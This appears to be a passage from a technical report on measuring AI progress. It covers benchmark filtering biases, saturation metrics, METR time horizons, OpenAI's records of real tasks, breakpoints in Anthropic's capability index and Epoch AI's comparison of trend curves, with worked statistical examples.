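When all questions are equally hard, v is zero and the model scores the full 20% on the rerun. If it has a 40% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest, v is 0.04 and it scores 15%. If it always solves the same fifth of the questions and never solves the others, it scores zero. Requiring more failures can also lower the rerun score. In the 40% example, keeping only questions the model has failed three times lowers it to about 7%.

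Removing the questions that one model solves can favor another model even when chance plays no part. Suppose models A and B can each solve 200 of the 1,000 questions, including 100 that both solve. If the makers remove the questions A solves, 800 remain. A solves none of these, even when rerun, but B solves 100, or 12.5%. B looks better on the finished test, although the two were equally good on the original questions. To measure the filter's whole effect, evaluators therefore need a model of the same generation that was not used for filtering.

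Filtering also concentrates faulty questions, because models fail those whatever their ability. If 5% of the 1,000 candidates have a wrong answer key and a model solves 80% of the sound ones, the filter keeps all 50 faulty questions but only 190 sound ones, so about a fifth of the finished test is impossible to pass. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems that o3 had struggled with. The rebound makes early progress look faster, but these faults make later progress look slower because they lower the highest possible score.

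Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known test to use such a filter. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected questions from experts around the world and rejected those that several leading models of late 2024 answered correctly. Human experts then reviewed the rest. When the exam appeared in January 2025, the leading models scored below 10%. DeepSeek-R1 was among them and was released after the filtering, so low scores were not limited to the models used as filters.

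By September 2026, the highest score in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra was 65.0%, from Claude Fable 5.1. The early scores already include any rebound, because they come from new runs on the finished exam. Even if the filter explained all of the first 10 points, 55 points would remain unexplained. Tools may explain some of those, since the model that scored 65.0% had tools and the early models did not.

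### Tests that still separate the models

Evaluators also drop tests that no longer separate the best models, which affects how fast raw scores seem to rise. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses an S-shaped curve to relate scores to capability, and scores on this curve rise fastest around 50%. If a test has a slope of 0.1 and capability grows by 15 points a year, a score near 50% rises about 37 percentage points a year, but a score near 99% rises only 1.5. An average over the tests that currently separate the models will therefore show rapid gains even if capability is growing no faster than before. The ECI corrects for this by estimating each test's difficulty.

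In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that help a benchmark stay useful. They started with 190 benchmarks named in 61 developer reports from January 2022 to November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and met other criteria, then added widely cited benchmarks and some that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests. The final sample had 60 text-only benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old.

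They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest level that seems attainable. If the models are indistinguishable but the scores could still rise, the benchmark has only stagnated. To measure saturation, they compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected error:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

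Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the error, and Akhtar and colleagues class values of 0.7 or more as high.

The error calculation uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. This makes a benchmark more likely to be rated as saturated. On a 400-question test with scores of 90% and 85%, the formula uses an effective size of 20 and gives an index of 0.79, which counts as high. With all 400 questions in the usual formula, the standard error would be 2.3 points and the 5-point gap would be statistically significant.

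The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can be high even when the top five models all score around 12%, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore measures whether the top models' scores are close together, not whether the models have mastered the test.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. The count depends heavily on the formula. When the researchers changed how the number of questions affects the error, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18% to 23% of them stayed in the same band out of five.

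Age and the number of test questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when all the properties were analyzed together. Age alone had a weak effect that was not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks from the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index even if the gap between models stays the same. But more questions also bring a real benefit, because a larger test can distinguish models that a smaller one cannot.

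Keeping test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, but only eight of the benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Tests with open-ended answers lasted no better than multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests seemed more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, though differences in age between the groups make this result tentative.

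The study compares tests of different ages at one point in time instead of following each test from its launch, so it can't predict how many months a new benchmark will last. Requiring an up-to-date leaderboard probably also excluded tests that saturated long ago and are no longer run, which would make old tests look more durable than they were. A snapshot also goes out of date quickly. The study lists ARC-AGI as still unsaturated despite long exposure, but in July 2026 ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version.

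### Levels and growth rates by field

A survey limited to software can be very misleading about how capable models are in other fields. When METR applied its method elsewhere, it found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR attributes the difference partly to models perceiving the screen poorly. Physical work is even harder to compare with coding. In the same note, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

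The growth rates differed much less. METR's July 2025 study of different fields found that horizons for computer use were growing at a rate similar to those for software and mathematics, while self-driving improved more slowly. If two fields have the same doubling time, one trails the other by a constant delay. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which takes about 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling, or 37 to 47 months at seven. Computer use would then trail software by two to four years.

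More recent figures from OpenAI show large differences between kinds of work within AI research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for August to October 2026 of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Among narrower tasks, agents succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions but 29% at building environments for training and testing models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some of the spread may come from task length, since answering a question usually takes less time than building an environment. Without earlier figures for each kind of work, these rates can't show whether the weaker areas are catching up.

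### OpenAI's records of real work

Records of what employees ask AI to do cover real work instead of artificial benchmark tasks. OpenAI published the first detailed records of this kind, for January to July, in September 2026 and updated them in November. It used an AI agent to classify whether each task succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It also grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and tracked whether someone had stepped in to help. Over the last six months of the September data, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

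From the September data on OpenAI's real tasks, Naam put the 80% time horizon at roughly 15 minutes. Agents succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks shorter than that. METR had estimated an 80% horizon of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, Naam also estimated horizons of four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The four-hour estimate is about 16 times the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks.

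Naam found July's results similar to the average for the whole seven months, which suggests little progress. OpenAI said the same data showed a general increase in success across several groups of task lengths. Both can be true if most of the improvement came on longer tasks, because those gains would hardly change the task length at which success falls to 80%.

In November, Naam raised the factor to 33 in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which implies a benchmark horizon of nearly nine hours, again estimated from ECI scores. Much of the growth in the gap since September therefore comes from extending the benchmark trend, not from new time-horizon measurements. Naam's other comparison, with Google, can't show whether a gap is growing because Google's chart covers only one period.

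The benchmark and the company data differ in several other ways.

| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set, the same for every model | Whatever researchers give to agents at the time |
| Human working time | Measured for many tasks, estimated for the rest | Estimated for all tasks |
| Judge of success | A scoring program | An AI classifier, with uncertain outcomes left out |
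| Human help | None | Sometimes given, so OpenAI separates aided from unaided successes |
| Instructions | Written for a test, mostly well defined | Written for daily work, sometimes ambiguous |

Naam acknowledged in September that the comparison was not like for like. The November adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks also accounts for faulty tools, but the two sets of tasks would still differ after any such correction. The factor of 33 therefore doesn't measure how much METR's chart exaggerates.

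### Whether a lower level means a slower rate

A large gap is compatible with equally fast progress. If horizons on real work are always shorter than benchmark horizons by a factor c, then

log₂ h(real) = log₂ h(benchmark) − log₂ c.

The last term is a constant, so both lines have the same slope. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at four months per doubling. Naam accepts this arithmetic and points out that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings, but argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly.

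OpenAI's November figures give this argument mixed support. Under METR's formula, they imply that the 50% horizon doubled about 1.4 times between March and October. The iXBT article reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI had been rising by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, that rate would mean 1.9 doublings over the same seven months. By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon on real work grew about three quarters as fast as the benchmarks implied, while the 80% horizon hardly grew at all.

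Failures unrelated to task length could explain why the 80% horizon stayed flat. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours on sound tasks, with METR's β equal to 1, but 12% of all tasks fail because the request is ambiguous or a tool breaks. Its measured 80% horizon is then 12 minutes. If its horizon on sound tasks doubles to four hours while these other failures rise to 16%, the measured 80% horizon is still 12 minutes, although the measured 50% horizon rises from 91 minutes to 163. If 20% of tasks failed for such reasons, the agent could not reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

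The 14% failure rate on OpenAI's shortest tasks suggests that failures caused by impossible requests could be common. These failures matter as much as any other to a manager deciding what to delegate. But someone estimating how fast models improve should treat them separately, because a better model can't fulfill an impossible request.

Changes in what people delegate can also hide progress. Suppose that in March, agents complete 50% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and 80% of their tasks are routine. Their overall success rate is 42%. By October, they complete 65% of routine tasks and 25% of difficult ones, but researchers trust them more and make 70% of their tasks difficult. The overall rate falls to 37%, even though the agents improved at both kinds of task. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

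The bias can also go in the opposite direction if researchers learn what agents are bad at and stop giving them those tasks. OpenAI cautioned in November that changes in which tasks are chosen may explain part of the rise in success. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove either bias, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

Other records of real work measure how much AI is used or what role it plays, rather than whether it succeeds. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agent working time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October. That is a doubling about every six weeks, but researchers can run more agents because the agents are cheaper, more convenient or more useful. Anthropic's published data classify how large a part Claude plays in research tasks. Naam notes that Claude collaborates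 on or leads more than 90% of them and completes none autonomously, but these figures give little indication of how long a task Claude can finish alone.

A company could measure the rate much more directly by saving a sample of real requests, with the files and tools needed to attempt them, and giving the same sample to each new model. People would still have to judge many of the results, and the sample would gradually become dated as the company's research changed. But the tasks would no longer change with researchers' confidence in the models, and running older models on the same requests would show how much of the improvement since March came from the models.

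## How start dates, breakpoints and curve shapes change the trend

Two analysts working from the same table of dated scores can report rates of progress that differ by a factor of two, without either making a mistake. This can happen if they start the trend line at different models, let its slope change at different dates, or fit different kinds of curve.

### The start date

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three starting years, on both the old set of 170 tasks and the new set of 228. The last column shows the yearly growth implied by the doubling times on the new set.

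| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the new figure since 2019 uses the old estimates for those three models.

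If horizons had always doubled at the same rate, a later start date would make the estimate noisier but not bias it. The fall in doubling time from 196 days to 89 is therefore a sign that growth sped up, which also appears with the old tasks. The fall is larger with the new tasks because they moved both ends of the trend line, lowering the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

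The choice matters most for forecasts. From Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon in November 2025, the three rates give horizons of about 22, 45 and 122 hours at the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, puts the horizon implied by the 2019–2025 trend at somewhat less than 20 hours by then. Its author already considered forecasts they had made a month earlier of AI's software engineering abilities much too conservative.

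A later start date doesn't always give a faster trend. Each doubling time in the next table is based on two points, a different starting model and Opus 4.5 as the endpoint.

| First model | Days before Opus 4.5 | Doubling time, new tasks | Doubling time, old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 273 | 113 days | 115 days |
| o3 | 222 | 158 days | 137 days |
| GPT-5 | 109 | 188 days | 102 days |

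On the new tasks, progress seems to slow as the start date moves later, which is the opposite of what METR's three periods show. On the old tasks, the shortest span gives the fastest rate. Changing the tasks moves the nine-month estimate by two days and the estimate from GPT-5 by 86 days, mainly because GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

Akimov, in the personal newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, fitted only the six months up to February 2026 and got a doubling time of 45.5 days. METR's fit since 2023 gave 122.6 days at the time. After METR corrected its curve-fitting in March, that figure rose only to about 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Such revisions can change a six-month fit much more than a three-year one.

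### The breakpoint in Anthropic's data

Anthropic introduced its own capability index, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. To look for acceleration, it kept each model's highest-scoring configuration and dropped every model that did not advance the frontier. It then fitted one line to the models before a breakpoint and another to the models after it, using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint in turn. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint.

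| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.3 |

The earlier slopes are almost the same, so nearly all the difference comes from the later ones. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line is based on only two models, released 61 days apart. A one-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change the slope by 365/61, or about 6 points a year.

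Moving the break back to Opus 4.5 adds a third model but less information than one might expect. The three release dates fall on days 0, 73 and 134. In a least-squares line, each score's influence on the slope is proportional to the distance between its date and the average date, which here gives weights of −69, 4 and 65. Opus 4.6 is so close to the middle that its score hardly matters, and the slope depends almost entirely on the first and last models. A one-point error in Mythos Preview's score would still change it by 2.6 points a year. (These figures assume that Anthropic fitted the later line separately. If it joined the two lines at the break, the numbers would differ, but the last model would still dominate.)

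Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview's error bars were quite large because few benchmarks were hard enough to place it precisely. Anthropic also did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd stressed that Mythos was a single data point and listed several possible explanations for it. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been behind on the index and caught up. Anthropic could also have increased training compute by more than it could sustain. Models could be acquiring general skills that make all kinds of long tasks easier, or AI could be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd found the first two explanations the most plausible, but one unusual point on a chart is not enough to distinguish between them.

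Todd also passed on a claim that Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, which made its scores slightly too high. Such a mistake would affect a comparison with Epoch AI's chart but could not create the bend, because shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change the ratio between the two slopes.

### Why a break found by searching needs a stricter test

The usual test for a break checks whether two slopes fit the data better than one by more than chance would be likely to produce. Its threshold is valid for a date fixed beforehand. An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the one with the strongest result is more likely to find a false break. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above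 5%.

In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out thresholds for the largest test statistic found in a search for a breakpoint. For a change in one coefficient, with a search over the middle 70% of the period, the 5% threshold is a little under 9, compared with 3.84 for a breakpoint date fixed in advance.

The search leaves out both ends of the period because a break there has too few points on one side. Mythos Preview was at the very end of Anthropic's data, so such a test would not have checked for a break at Opus 4.6. The thresholds also come from large-sample theory, but Anthropic's trend line before Mythos was based on eight models.

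With so few points, it is better to check how often the method gives false alarms. Suppose eight successive models deviate from a steady trend only by chance. The probability that at least one is more than two standard errors off is about 31%, and an analyst who examines the trend at every release will notice that model. Anthropic checked for this problem by refitting the index at each past release date with only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. The system card describes the check but does not give its results.

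Information from outside the chart can also justify a break. If analysts know that developers changed how they train models in a certain month, they can test for a break in that month without searching across other dates. But they need to have chosen the event for reasons other than the bend they can already see.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 report on acceleration goes furthest in varying the analyst's choices and publishing the results. It uses four measures of capability:

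- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with an added score for GPT-3.5 that extends it back to March 2022;
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index, built with item response theory from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and results from the MathArena project;
- an index built in a similar way from WeirdML V2.

Epoch AI also chose the data points in four ways. The first version includes only record-setting models. The second includes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third uses the best score available on each day, so the chart stays flat between records. The fourth also has a value for every day, but the values follow a straight line from each record to the next, which prevents a period with many releases from looking like fast progress.

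It fitted eight curves to each of these data sets.

| Curve | Equation | What it can describe |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a change of slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a breakpoint | A single bend |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
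| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A rate that keeps multiplying |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value at a finite date |

For METR's measure, y is already a logarithm, so the exponential curve means that the number of doublings per year itself grows exponentially.

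A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data more closely than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data left out of the fit. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the error on all later data. It then added one observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until no data remained. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next release and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided beforehand to treat the six-month error as the main result.

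Epoch AI tested how stable the ranking was by dropping single observations or, in the daily versions, blocks of 10% of the data. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

The reasoning split gave the best predictions across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. The finding held for all four ways of choosing points. But on each measure alone, several of the accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The results are strong evidence that progress since 2023 has not followed a single straight line, though they only weakly indicate which trend fits best.

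The word "reasoning" also covers several changes. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, giving models more computation to produce answers, and training them to write out their reasoning before answering. The split can't show which of these changes mattered.

The straight line fit best on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's tight limits differ from the conditions recent training has targeted. The other measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

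The choice of candidates also limits the result, because the five curved shapes all accelerate and only the split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown. The tests overlap as well, since a strong model from 2025 appears in the later data for many successive windows, so the comparison has far fewer independent trials than windows.

### Different shapes, same data

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* includes a curve that levels off. It rebuilds METR's analysis as a Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions with data to give a range of plausible values. The reanalysis fits tasks, models and trend together, whereas METR estimates the horizons first and then the trend. It also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, while METR's curve treats them as equally hard.

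The author tried four shapes for ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to steady doubling; a quadratic and a power law, which allow growth to accelerate; and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted METR's January 2026 data about equally well, but they gave widely different forecasts of when models will succeed half the time at very long tasks.

| Shape | One-month tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
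|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), in line with METR's estimate of 131 days. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. Fitting this curve hardly changed the date assumed at the outset, so the data contained almost no information about that date.

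METR's Thomas Kwa replied that data back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a power law that bends only slightly upward. The author then added the older models and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although none of them fitted a visible kink in the data well. METR declines to fit an S-curve because growth in its data has shown no sign of slowing. When data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

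This seems to contradict Epoch AI, which found that acceleration beat a straight line on METR's measure. The results probably differ partly because the two analyses test different things. The reanalysis compares shapes with a leave-one-out score, which usually measures how well the rest of the data predict a single result. If that result is one model's performance on one task, the model's performance on the other tasks already reveals its ability, so the shape of the trend makes little difference. Epoch AI removed all the later models, which is a harder test of the trend. Neither analysis has enough models to settle the shape.

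The reanalysis also argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because very hard tasks of a given length lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Kwa and his colleague Alex Barry replied that METR's curve already reflects this spread in difficulty, since METR fits it to easy and hard tasks together. The author withdrew part of the claim. Barry's Bayesian model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose human times are only estimates, which the reanalysis did not treat separately. The dispute is more about the height of the trend line than its slope. By the author's calculation, even a tenfold correction would delay most forecasts by only about a year.

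### Whether the logistic curve creates the trend

A more basic criticism is that METR's method would produce a straight line from almost any data. *How to game the METR plot* argues that because METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost bound to continue the trend. To support this, the author estimated horizons from each model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, without using the results on individual tasks. With a curve slope of 0.7 for every model, these estimates reproduced METR's trend.

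This is partly right, as a simple example shows. Suppose a test has ten tasks, each twice as long as the one before, and every model solves all tasks up to some length and none beyond it. Each additional task solved then doubles the horizon, whatever curve the analyst fits. But the test doesn't determine how long developers need to produce a model that solves the next task. If they need four months each time, the horizon doubles every four months, but if they need four months, then eight, then sixteen, the chart bends downward. The task spacing therefore explains why a steady rise in accuracy appears as steady doubling, but not why accuracy rises steadily. A METR employee who replied to the post gave much the same explanation.

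Other replies replaced the logistic curve. The METR employee used a straight line in the logarithm of task length and still found exponential growth. Another reader estimated success at each length only from tasks of similar length. The trend was similar, but the intervals were wider because each estimate drew on fewer tasks. The post's author then leaned towards accepting that the logistic curve did not matter, but still argued that METR's tasks match developers' priorities too closely.

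guyko81, in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, tested this on 18 models with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success does not rise as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon doubled every 130 days, compared with 121 for the logistic curve. For the 80% horizon the order was reversed, with 111 days for isotonic regression and 121 for the logistic curve. Individual models moved much more. GPT-5's 50% horizon came out at 1.8 hours, about half of METR's January figure.

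METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried eleven alternatives and found that reasonable ones changed the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5, and most other models' horizons by less. GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 are seven and a half doublings apart, so cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of 1.5 would lengthen the doubling time by only about 8%. The exponential trend since 2023 therefore doesn't depend on the logistic curve, though the most recent part of the trend is more sensitive to that choice.

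The post's point about the small number of tasks is harder to answer. In 2025, the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's set contained only 14 tasks in that range, so one or two extra successes could noticeably change a horizon. The scale of the chart also makes small gains in accuracy look larger. One commenter noted that o3 scored 66% overall, GPT-5 70% and Opus 4.5 75%, while the horizon roughly tripled from o3 to Opus 4.5.

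### Errors that a fitted line can hide

A standard trend fit treats the points as independent, but errors are often correlated across models. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every attempt on tasks of two to four hours. METR had only six tasks in that range, most of them hacking contests, and the author suspects that Anthropic was cautious about teaching its models to hack. If so, one training policy lowered the horizons of several Claude models. If that policy changed, the horizons of all later Claude models would rise, and an analyst who counted each model as separate confirmation would be too confident that progress had accelerated.

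Shared errors can also make a comparison more secure than it looks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that the intervals for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially, although the newer model was obviously better. METR calculates each interval separately, as if each model had been tested on its own random sample of tasks, but the models are mostly tested on the same ones. If two models' errors each have a standard deviation of one doubling, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.4 doublings when the errors are independent, but only 0.6 when they have a correlation of 0.8. To measure the difference properly, an analyst should resample the tasks repeatedly, using the same resampled tasks for both models in each round, and compare the two horizons each time.

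Another mistake is to treat estimated scores as exact. A line through two points fits them perfectly, so the scatter around the line can't be used to estimate uncertainty. Anthropic's slope of 67.4 points a year, for example, comes from just two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, 61 days apart. The published intervals for more recent Anthropic models imply a standard error of about 2 points. If the two scores had independent errors of that size, the standard error of their difference would be 2.8 points, or 17 points a year over 61 days. The slope's 95% interval would then run from about 34 to 101 points a year.

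Even that may be too narrow, because Anthropic computed its intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the data moves the result only about half as much as collecting a new sample would. The intervals in the Bayesian reanalysis are also too narrow, as its author acknowledges, because like METR's they leave out errors in the human times.

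Publishing only the analyses that give a neat or striking result does the most damage, because readers can't see what was left out. Suppose progress is perfectly steady and an analyst tries 20 combinations of start date, model selection and curve. If each has an independent 5% chance of indicating acceleration, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Real combinations overlap, which lowers the figure, but there are many of them, with 128 combinations of measure, selection and curve in Epoch AI's report alone. The report avoids this problem by publishing the comparison instead of only the most impressive fit. Anthropic likewise reported the ratio of 1.86 along with 4.3.

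A close fit is weak evidence that a trend line is reliable. On METR's tasks, the line relating the time humans take to models' average success has an R² (the share of variation that the line explains) of 0.83. When a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* removed the very short SWAA tasks, R² fell to 0.51 but the slope stayed almost the same. METR had created those tasks partly to widen the range of task lengths. A wider range gives the line more variation to explain, which raises R² even if the slope is the same.

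### Rules fixed in advance, omitted points and scored forecasts

Analysts can limit their freedom by writing down the start date, the rule for selecting models and the main measure of success before new results arrive. Epoch AI did part of this when it chose the six-month error in advance. Todd listed indicators to watch after Mythos Preview, including its 80% time horizon and the scores of the next one or two big releases. From Anthropic's index, Todd expected an 80% horizon of around six hours. METR later estimated three hours, which was still more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.6, so the result supported a real jump, though a smaller one than Todd expected.

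A rule for which models to include also has to cover near-ties. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 in July 2026 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3), nominally its highest score so far, compared with 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation, treating it as not having advanced the frontier, because the difference was far too small to be meaningful. That is defensible, but a strict rule that included every record-setter would have added a nearly flat step and lowered the later slope. An analyst who decides in advance how to handle near-ties doesn't have to choose after seeing the result.

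Leaving out one point at a time shows how much a trend depends on individual models. A least-squares fit to the four record-setting models in METR's January table, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, gives a doubling time of 120 days.

| Model left out | Doubling time of the other three |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 158 days |
| o3 | 111 days |
| GPT-5 | 124 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95 days |

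The range of 95 to 158 days includes METR's rate since 2023 and a value close to its rate since 2024. An analyst with only these four models could not choose between the two rates. The test does not detect errors that all the points share, because removing one model leaves the tasks and human times unchanged.

Scoring forecasts on later models is harder to manipulate, because nobody can adjust a line to results that don't exist yet, but it can take a long time. METR's three doubling times, extended from Opus 4.5 to the release date of Opus 4.6, predict horizons of 6.9, 7.8 and 9.4 hours. METR's corrected estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours that contains all three predictions. Lines with doubling times of 89 and 131 days take about nine months to differ by a factor of two. Even then, a single new model would usually not distinguish them if its errors were as large as those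 for Opus 4.6, so the test needs several models and a task set hard enough to measure them.

The lines from Anthropic's analysis diverge much faster. Between Mythos Preview in April and Opus 5 in July, the slope with a break at Opus 4.6 would have added about 20 points, and the slope with a break at Opus 4.5 about 8. Yet Opus 5 scored less than a point above Mythos 5, and Anthropic had found that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the old trend. Opus models are smaller than Mythos models, so these results do not rule out faster progress at the frontier. In the autumn, METR examined Anthropic's data, including unreleased models, and found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, or about 29 points a year. That is close to the 28.8 points a year from the break at Opus 4.5, though the two estimates share some models. It is less than half of the 67.4 from the two-model segment.
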